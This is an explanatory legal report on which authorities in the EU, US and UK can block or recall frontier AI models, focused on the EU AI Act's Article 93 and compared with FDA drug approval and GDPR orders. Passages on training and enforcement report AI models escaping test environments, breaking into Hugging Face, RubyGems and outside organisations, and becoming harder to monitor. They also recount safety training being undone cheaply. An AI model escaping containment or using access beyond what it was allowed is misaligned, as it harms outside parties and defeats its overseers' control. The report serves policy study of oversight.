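# Existing Legal Authority to Block a Frontier AI Training Run or Deployment

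## What it means to block a model, and at which stages it can be done

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that roughly matches or exceeds the most capable models at the time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most government rules for these companies cover what they must document, report or test. A power to block is narrower than that. It is a legal power to forbid, suspend or reverse a model's training or its deployment (making it available for use), with a penalty for a company that disobeys.

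Who can block a model became a practical question in 2026. In June, Anthropic shut down its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control order. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September US senators were negotiating a draft law that would let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft is not law, and for now the power to block a model in the United States depends largely on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. The European Union has its own AI law, while the United Kingdom relies mostly on cooperation.

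### From chips to open weights

Developing a model begins with buying or renting computing power. Pre-training, the first and largest part of a training run, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Some developers own the chips and others rent them from a computing provider. An order at this stage can therefore bar a chip maker from shipping chips, or a provider from renting them out, without being addressed to the developer. Such an order is easier to police than one about software because chips are physical goods that someone has to deliver, house and power. But it does not affect a developer whose data centre is already full of chips, and it has to specify which use it forbids, because the same chips also run finished models and serve other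 kinds of computing.

To stop a training run, the developer or the data centre operator has to halt the computation, which is simple. But developers save copies of the model weights (the numbers learned in training) at intervals, so a halted run leaves a partly trained model in storage. An order that only required the run to stop would leave the company free to use that copy or resume training from it elsewhere. The order would also have to cover post-training, the later and cheaper rounds of training that turn the raw model into a useful one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to computing power spent while a model is in use, and an order limited to the large initial run would cover neither.

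The authority must also know that the run is taking place. It helps that a developer can calculate the amount of computation in advance, which is one reason the EU AI Act sets its presumption of "systemic risk" at 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). But Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, call training compute a coarse measure because its link with capability changes as methods become more efficient.

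Once a model's weights exist, the company's own staff can use it without a public launch or any customers. Outsiders know little about models deployed internally in this way. An order to end internal deployment would require the company to cut off its own employees and any automated systems that run on the model. To verify compliance, the authority would need access to logs, an on-site inspector or an informant, because nobody outside the company would notice the change.

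In a limited release, the company admits selected customers, sometimes before extending access to larger groups. In a public release, anyone can sign up. Both usually work over the internet. The customer sends a request to servers that the developer controls, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. As Toh and Jain point out, a company that hosts its model this way can monitor use, limit it, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. An order to stop can require any of these, and the company can comply by closing accounts or switching off the service. This hurts customers who have built products on the model. A national authority also has to decide whether it wants the model switched off everywhere or only for certain people, and the narrower order works only if the company can tell its users apart.

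An open-weight release puts a model's weights on a public site for anyone to download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats this as the critical boundary because people who have downloaded a model can copy, alter, run and share it without the developer's knowledge. A government can still order the developer to take the file down, and platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove it. Removal is a real obstacle for casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. Recalling the model would require finding every copy, on private machines in many countries, and compelling each holder to delete it. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it.

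Copies also do not reliably keep the original safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Few users have the skill or the wish to do this, but one person who does can distribute the altered copy to many others, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes. How much this matters depends on how capable the open models are. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on biological-risk questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. An order against an open-weight release therefore has to come before the weights are uploaded. A theft of closed weights would create much the same problem, and the authority would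 not have a release date as advance notice.

The last stage is withdrawal, which is possible at any time for a model that the developer hosts. Withdrawal leaves the weights on the company's servers, where staff can keep using them unless the order also forbids that. Others may already have copied some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger model's answers. Distillation requires only access to those answers, so it works on closed models too.

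### Five kinds of power, two of which block

Laws on dangerous products give public bodies five kinds of power. They differ most in what happens after an authority concludes that a model is dangerous.

| Power | What the authority may do | Effect on a model it considers dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| To demand information | Require reports, documents and answers | None; the authority knows more |
| To test | Examine the model itself | None; a bad result has no consequence of its own |
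| To impose conditions | Require safeguards, security measures or audits | The model stays in use; the company may owe a fine |
| To forbid in advance (a licence requirement) | Withhold a permission without which training or release is unlawful | The model stays off until the authority agrees |
| To suspend or recall | Order a company to end or undo something it was free to start | The model goes off, as far as anyone can still retrieve it |

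A government can require developers to report on a model without blocking it, as President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, did. According to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), developers of certain powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training, the security of their weights and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. A company could have reported an alarming result and released the model immediately afterward without breaching the order.

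Conditions come closer to a block. A demanding condition may delay a release or lead a company that cannot meet it to give up. But if the company releases the model anyway, the usual remedy is a fine, and the model remains available during any legal dispute. A requirement that an authority certify compliance before release is a licence requirement, and a power to switch the model off for a breach is a power to suspend, whatever the statute calls them.

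Two American bills, neither of them law, show the difference between a permit requirement and a power to suspend. The Ban Superintelligence Act, described in Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026), would require laboratories to get a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before working on "advanced" AI. The bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. If the authority does nothing, a permit system blocks the work, and the developer must make its case to proceed, whereas a power to suspend lets the work continue until the authority discovers the danger and acts. Either power can work for hosted models, but one that applies only after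 release comes too late for open weights.

The first three powers are still useful, because an authority that had the power to suspend but no right to information would seldom know when to use it.

### Six questions, with drug approval as the example

Statutes that seem to give a regulator the final decision may work slowly, cover few cases, or carry penalties small enough to ignore. Six questions help identify these limits.

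1. Who decides? It may be a minister, an official or a court, and some laws forbid the holder to delegate.
2. What triggers the power? It may take proven harm, a risk, a broken rule or merely the lack of a permit.
3. Which stage of the model's life does it reach?
4. How fast does it work? An order that takes three months cannot stop an upload planned for tomorrow.
5. What does disobedience cost? A rich company can treat a small fine as a fee.
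6. Who can review the decision, and at what point?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a clear veto over new drugs, and it holds the other powers as well. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes how it audits companies, approves their test protocols and evaluates the results. Its veto rests on section 505 of the US Congress's *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), under which nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. The statute assigns the decision to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, but in ordinary cases a senior FDA official makes it. A new drug without an approval is barred even if nobody has found it harmful.

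The FDA can block human trials of a drug as well as its sale. A company must wait 30 days after filing its plans before it starts a trial, according to the University of North Carolina's guide *IND Application Process*, and the agency can object during that time. It can also stop a trial that is under way. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* describes this as a clinical hold, which a division director can impose by telephone, with written reasons following up to 30 days later. Approval for sale takes much longer, six to ten months for a complete application according to FDA's *Step 4*, a guide for patients. Once a drug is approved, the Secretary can withdraw it after giving notice and the chance of a hearing, or suspend it at once for an "imminent hazard to the public health" and offer the hearing afterwards. Only the Secretary or an acting Secretary may order this suspension.

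Selling an unapproved drug is an offence under the US Code's *Prohibited Acts and Penalties*. The Code's *Penalties* section allows up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. These maximums rise to three years and $10,000 for a repeat offence or one committed with intent to defraud or mislead. The threat of prison deters a large company more than the fines do.

A company can challenge a refusal in a federal court of appeals, but only once the refusal is final. In the D.C. Circuit's *Nostrum Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2022), a generic drug maker challenged an agency letter listing the defects in its application. The court dismissed the case because the letter was an interim step and the application was still pending. A regulator that requires a licence can therefore keep a product off the market for some time before any judge considers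 the merits.

FDA-style approval fits frontier AI imperfectly. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that approval regulation would suit its risks badly if lawmakers applied it simplistically. Training typically lasts several months, as *Certified Safe* (2024) notes, so a review on the FDA's timetable could take longer than the run. The FDA also loses little by waiting until someone proposes to give a new compound to a patient, because a compound in a laboratory affects almost nobody, but a company can use a model internally as soon as training ends. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, therefore imagine separate gates for training, for the release of weights and for access over the internet, and they conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law to create them.

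### Express powers, stretched powers and pressure

The FDA's veto is an express power, meaning that the legislature wrote it to keep a certain kind of product off the market, and it undisputedly covers drugs. A stretched power comes from a law written for another purpose. The Defense Production Act, for instance, dates from the Korean War and lets the President require companies to fill defence contracts before other orders. LawAI considers whether a President could use it to order a developer to give other work priority over a dangerous model, and judges that this would be unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. Its short answer on whether existing US law could support a full system of oversight is "no".

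An order based on a stretched reading of an existing power may still stop a model for a while, especially if it takes effect before a court can hear the case, but it is vulnerable once the case is heard. In the United States, the company can invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic or political importance.

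An official can press a company for a delay without any statutory authority. The company may agree because it wants government contracts, fears an investigation or shares the official's concern. It can lawfully refuse, and if it agrees, there may be no order for a court to review. Outsiders may find it hard to tell a request from a command. A White House order of June 2026 set up a process for evaluating frontier models, and its text rules out reading it as a licensing regime. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes pre-approval of AI, calls the process only "supposedly" voluntary. Whether it is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a company that declines.

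The bodies with some claim to one or other of these powers are the following:

- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.
- Data-protection and consumer-protection authorities apply general laws on personal data and fair dealing to AI companies.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls.
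- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with developers.
- The US President holds emergency and defence powers over industry.
- The US Department of Defense chooses its suppliers and can exclude a company from them.
- State attorneys general enforce the frontier-AI laws of states such as California and New York.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with developers.
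- UK ministers hold emergency powers under general legislation.

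## The EU AI Office's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the only power in the three jurisdictions that a legislature wrote specifically to take a general-purpose AI model off the market. The power has been enforceable since 2 August 2026 and belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which acts through its AI Office. National regulators do not share it, but they can make orders against the same companies under privacy law. The Act applies to any "provider", meaning a company that develops a model and supplies it in the EU, wherever its headquarters or servers are.

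Under the Act, a provider that has done its own tests and paperwork can release a model without a licence or other prior approval. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before their release in the EU, but the Act does not oblige a company to wait for such an evaluation. The Commission can usually act only after release.

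### Which models the rules cover

Articles 51 and 52 define the Act's category for frontier models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. That total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by moving work out of pre-training. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would cross it in about 29 days, and a hundred thousand in about three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. One criterion is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

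A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies can calculate this in advance, so the Commission may receive the notice during training, but the notice has no effect on the run. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the model stays in the systemic-risk category if the Commission disagrees.

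Articles 53 and 54 require providers of all general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Article 55 adds safety duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must test the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they carry systemic risk, so the provider of an open-weight frontier model has all of these duties.

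Most large developers follow a Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to meet these duties. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while Meta did not sign and can expect more questions from the Commission as a result. Under the Code's safety chapter, a company defines in advance how much risk it will accept, and continues developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. This is the closest the EU regime comes to a rule for stopping a training run, and the company applies it to itself. The company must also assign responsibility for risk internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of one of the Code's commitments, lists four roles that a provider must assign: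 risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

### From an alert to an evaluation

The Commission can start an inquiry on its own initiative, but Article 90 also lets a scientific panel prompt one. The panel is an advisory body of 60 independent experts, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk and the Commission has not classified it. The alert must give reasons. The Commission does not have to act on it, but may use its other powers to investigate after informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

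Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the Board, if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires a request for access to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusal.

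The European Commission's procedural rules from July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, make this access very broad. The Commission can request access to the model weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, at any level available to the provider's own employees. It can require the provider to disable logging so that the company cannot see which tests the evaluators run. Independent experts may carry out the evaluations if they have no ties to the company that compromise their independence.

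The results of an evaluation matter because they can support a request under Article 93.

### What Article 93 allows

Article 93 lists three measures that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate". The table is based on the text in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024).

| Clause | What the Commission may request | Condition in the clause itself |
|---|---|---|
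| (a) | Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None, though it presupposes a failure to comply |
| (b) | Measures to mitigate a risk | An Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at EU level |
| (c) | Restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it | None |

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the products built on models. Withdrawal prevents further supply, and recall also ends use by existing customers, for instance by disabling the product. For a hosted model, a restriction might limit access to vetted firms, a withdrawal would stop new sales, and a recall would also shut off existing accounts. These measures cover only the EU market, so a provider could comply fully and still sell the same model elsewhere.

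Clause (a) omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties, so the Commission cannot use it to demand a risk assessment that a company has skipped. The Commission would have to evaluate the model and use clause (b), go straight to clause (c), or fine the company for the breach.

Under clause (b), the Commission can request a filter on dangerous biology questions only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, clause (c), read literally, lets it request the removal of the whole model without an evaluation or such a concern. There is a case for the literal reading, because the legislature put a condition in clause (b) and left it out of the next line, which looks deliberate. It also makes practical sense, because a provider that could not lose its market until an evaluation was complete would have a reason to obstruct the evaluation.

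Recital 164, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supports a narrower reading. It presents restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways to make providers comply with their obligations, which implies that the Commission must first find a breach. A recital cannot override an article, but the EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles. They also apply a general principle of proportionality, under which the Commission would have to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. The Commission itself describes the power in similar terms. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary".

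If a provider has met all its duties and its model still turns out to be dangerous, the literal reading allows a withdrawal and the narrower one does not. This difference may matter little in practice, because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and a model that remains dangerous is some evidence that its provider has not done so. Under either reading, a court would probably uphold a withdrawal based on a completed evaluation. A withdrawal based on little more than a panel's alert would be much easier to challenge.

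Before it requests a measure such as a withdrawal, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their conduct without admitting a violation. A regulator short of staff will often prefer binding commitments to a withdrawal.

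### Whether a provider can refuse

Article 93 says the Commission may "request" that a provider withdraw a model, but such a request is in substance an order. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The procedural rules support this reading for evaluations, since they describe the Commission as adopting a "decision" when it requests access, but they contain no matching phrase for withdrawals.

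Whether a request for withdrawal is binding affects when a company can challenge it in court. A company can ask the EU's General Court to annul an act of the Commission, normally within two months, but only if the act has binding legal effects. The company could therefore challenge a binding request at once, but might have to refuse a non-binding one, wait for a fine and challenge the fine. Going to court does not automatically suspend the Commission's act. To have it suspended, the company would have to persuade the judges that it has a plausible case and would suffer serious harm if it had to wait for the judgment.

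Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which governs how authorities enforce product rules. The AI Office must state its exact grounds and explain how to appeal. Before acting, it must give the provider at least ten working days to be heard, unless the matter is too urgent. If it acts without a hearing, it must hold one as soon as possible afterwards.

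Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The same ceiling applies whether the provider breaches its duties under the Act or refuses to provide information, give access or carry out a requested measure. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for obstructing inquiries, but that ceiling comes from Article 99 and applies to false information given to national authorities. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

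If a company still refuses, the Commission has few ways to compel it. The Act gives the Commission no power to seize weights or enter a data centre and switch a model off. The Commission can collect a fine through national courts wherever the company has assets in the EU. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also lets it impose penalties for each day a company fails to comply, but Article 101 of the AI Act does not. The July procedural rules mention "periodic penalty payments" in provisions on time limits, but rules of this rank cannot create a penalty that the legislature left out of the Act.

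The Commission has one possible way around this. Under the market surveillance regulation, an authority may require internet companies to restrict access to a website if it has no other way to remove a serious risk. The AI Office has market surveillance powers over AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. But the Act sets different duties for systems and models, so a chatbot may comply even if its underlying model does not. Blocking a chatbot's website to enforce a model's withdrawal under Article 93 would stretch that power.

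### The urgent order in the July rules

Article 5(3) of the procedural rules of July 2026 allows the Commission to order "interim measures" before it opens any proceedings, a power that the Act does not contain. The Commission may use it when a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act covers makes the matter urgent. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks sound at first sight. The measures may include preventing a model from reaching the market.

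This is the only EU provision that could stop an open-weight release before the upload. It is faster than Article 93 because it requires neither an alert nor a completed evaluation, but its legal basis is doubtful. The Commission adopted the rules under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which let it set the details of evaluations and of proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither article mentions interim measures, whereas the Digital Services Act itself includes a power to order them. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* described the draft rules as creating no new substantive obligations, which is normal for procedural rules but hard to reconcile with a power to keep a product off the market.

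The Commission can answer that the clause closely tracks the exception for urgent cases in Article 18 of the market surveillance regulation, which Article 94 already applies to providers. On this view, an interim order is a request under Article 93(1)(c) made urgently, with the hearing afterwards, and the Commission can fine a provider 3% of turnover for ignoring it. If a court instead saw the order as a separate power, it might annul the order for lack of a basis in the Act, and Article 101 would provide no fine for disobeying it, though the Commission could still fine the underlying infringement. A company planning a release the next morning would have to decide which view to rely on, and most would probably wait.

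### From alert to withdrawal: an example

Suppose an invented company, Norland AI, has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and sells access to a hosted model in the EU. The scientific panel suspects that the model can plan attacks on power grids for people with little training. The law sets only one of the periods below, the ten working days for a hearing. The others are guesses that assume the process moves quickly.

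| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The panel sends the AI Office a qualified alert under Article 90 |
| 7 | The Commission requests Norland's test results under Article 91 |
| 21 | Norland replies, but has no results for the current version |
| 35 | After consulting the Board, the Commission requests access under Article 92 |
| 42 to 84 | Independent experts test the model and confirm the danger |
| 84 to 98 | In a structured dialogue Norland offers a filter, which the experts defeat |
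| 98 to 112 | Norland has ten working days to comment on a planned withdrawal |
| 119 | The Commission requests withdrawal within a week, under Article 93 |
| 126 | Norland closes the model to EU customers, or refuses |

The process takes 18 weeks, and the model stays available throughout unless the Commission makes an interim order. The US order of June 2026, which cut off all of Anthropic's users, including those in Europe, worked far faster.

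If Norland refuses, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply. The fine can then reach 3% of €20 billion, or €600 million. The Commission must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate, so it might set a lower figure.

A €600 million fine is about 11 days of Norland's worldwide turnover, or about 44 days of its EU sales if a quarter of its sales came from there. A company whose main product was at stake could lose more than that by obeying, so refusing might look worthwhile for a few months. But it would be a poor long-term plan for a firm with European customers and offices, because the Commission could make a new request and fine the company again if it refused that one too.

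### Whether the rules reach training

All of this applies only to a model that is already on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act if they happen before a model is placed on the market or put into service, and a training run is plainly development. The definition of a general-purpose model, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

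Other parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with a complete exemption. The duty to notify can fall due during training. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run. The Commission repeated this view in comments quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), saying that the safety duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code of Practice also covers development.

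The two sets of provisions fit together if the duties attach to models that a company goes on to release. On this reading, a provider that skips its risk assessment during training would breach Article 55 if it then put the model on the EU market, but would breach little or nothing if it never did. The Act would therefore affect what happens during training without giving anyone the power to interrupt it. The Commission's lifecycle language goes further, and no court has tested it.

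Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 gave urgency to the question of whether the Act covers models still being tested. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their environment and broken into the platform Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told the broadcaster Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it a stretch to say that a model's maker has put it into service when it escapes from a test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product enters the market, and that these models had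 not formally entered it.

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the opposing view. The official conceded that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but said the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the case of Hugging Face, which has European customers. The Commission compares this to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The last sentence of Article 2(8) gives this view some support because it excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, so an escape is unlikely to qualify.

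The text better supports Scannell's reading for unreleased models. But the exemption ends when a model goes on sale, so a company cannot rely on it when testing a model already available in the EU.

Even if the Commission prevailed, it would obtain only a finding of inadequate risk assessment and perhaps a fine. Clause (c) of Article 93 concerns a model's availability on the market, and a training run does not make a model available. Clause (b) is broader, since "mitigation measures" could in theory include a pause in further training. To use it this way, the Commission would have to evaluate an unfinished model, persuade a court that Article 2(8) did not prevent it from acting, and then rely on fines to stop computation that usually takes place in another country. It can more credibly warn a company during training that it will restrict the finished model's availability in Europe.

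### Internal use, older models and the Digital Omnibus

The Act has no article on models that a company uses only internally. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply to a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and the use does not affect people's rights. An unreleased model that sorts a laboratory's internal documents would therefore fall outside the Act. A model that writes most of the code for the laboratory's commercial products is a harder case, since the company could hardly provide those products without it. The guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties.

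Withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop its developer from using it internally. The Commission could try to restrict internal use as a mitigation measure under clause (b), but it would face the same difficulties of evidence and jurisdiction as with training.

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Until then their providers cannot be in breach of the duties for models, so whether the Commission can already withdraw such a model depends on the dispute over clause (c). More advanced models have been released since, but the 2027 deadline may cover some of them too, because the guidelines treat later versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. A company could argue that a 2026 release is legally an old model if it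 was developed from a run in early 2025. The law firm advises providers to document which models they consider exempt and why.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, did not change the powers over models. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also gave the AI Office supervision of AI systems that come from the same company as their underlying model, and of those built into very large platforms and search engines. Christoph warned in May, while the amendments were still under negotiation, that these new tasks would strain the office's staff further.

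### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission's official FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, which began in the year before the Commission's powers took effect, the AI Office and a provider discuss how the company assesses and reduces risks. The FAQ says that the Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient, and that one important thing would not change in August.

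The AI Office still took its first formal step quickly, sending out requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", a phrase from EU competition law, under which a company may ignore a simple request but may not answer it falsely. Article 101 of the AI Act also allows a fine for failing to reply. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties. More than 30 companies received a request. Cornelißen notes that most had no informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

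Public statements grew sharper in September as reports of escaped AI agents accumulated. Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control, and spoke publicly of recalls in connection with particular incidents, which Cornelißen describes as new. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. According to Soares, the Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report the Act required about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

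In October the Commission formally questioned the two companies about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. It had judged the documents they provided voluntarily to be insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Both companies had answered by 24 November. Regnier declined to publish the number of incidents, according to a Taiwanese news report (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*).

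Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the companies' answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. So by 6 December the Commission had requested information from both companies under Article 91 but had fined neither, and it had announced no Article 93 measure against any provider. Formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine but would not by themselves take a model off the market.

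### Staff and political room

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people just before the powers took effect. The Taiwanese report says the EU added a 38-person enforcement team at the end of July. Either number is small compared with the companies the office supervises. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph also says few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models. The shortage directly affects withdrawals, because the legally safest route to one includes an evaluation.

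The Commission replies that it has built the structures it needs. It can draw on the scientific panel and outside experts, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Central enforcement also helps. Christoph points out that a single body handles every case against a model provider, whereas the EU's privacy law depends on authorities in 27 countries, some short of resources. But none of this shows that the office could run several difficult evaluations at once.

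Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, does not think the AI Office needs new powers. Benifei told Soares that it can already inspect, restrict and recall models, and that the Commission must now give it political backing, money and expertise. An open letter from three civil-society groups, which Uuk summarises, asks EU leaders to support the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, is less sure that removal would achieve much. Pandit told Soares that a provider can shut down the offending model and say that it now uses a different one.

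The political obstacle to using this power comes mostly from the United States. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a separate law on digital markets, and the most likely targets of a withdrawal are American companies. The EU also waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June to share it. The Commission has nonetheless opened cases against large platforms, including American ones. It began proceedings against X within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act in 2023, and cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. Christoph notes that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year.

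## Data-protection and consumer-protection orders against AI models

In March 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users for about four weeks. The Garante had no mandate over AI and relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which covers almost any organisation that handles information about identifiable people. Ireland's regulator has since used the same law to halt training on Europeans' social media posts. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has made companies destroy models.

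These authorities have express power over data or dishonest business practices. They stretch that power when their real aim is to keep a dangerous model out of use.

### What the GDPR lets an authority stop

Each EU country has an independent data-protection authority, and Article 58(2) of the *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* (2016) gives them all the same corrective powers. An authority can warn a company, order it to change its practices or erase data, or impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". The GDPR does not require the authority to get a court's approval first, although Irish law does for an urgent suspension. A company that disobeys can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with 3% under the AI Act. A company can challenge the order in the national courts.

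The GDPR defines processing so broadly that it includes collecting, storing and using data. Training a model on web pages therefore counts as processing the personal data in those pages, and a chatbot processes personal data whenever users type in details about themselves. A data-protection authority can act during training or once the chatbot is in use. But its order applies to the data, so a developer told to stop using certain people's data can remove it and continue the training run.

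If a company has no establishment in the EU, the GDPR applies only where its processing of personal data relates to offering goods or services to people there or to monitoring their behaviour. Such a company can argue that the GDPR doesn't cover training a model in Texas before it offers anything in Europe.

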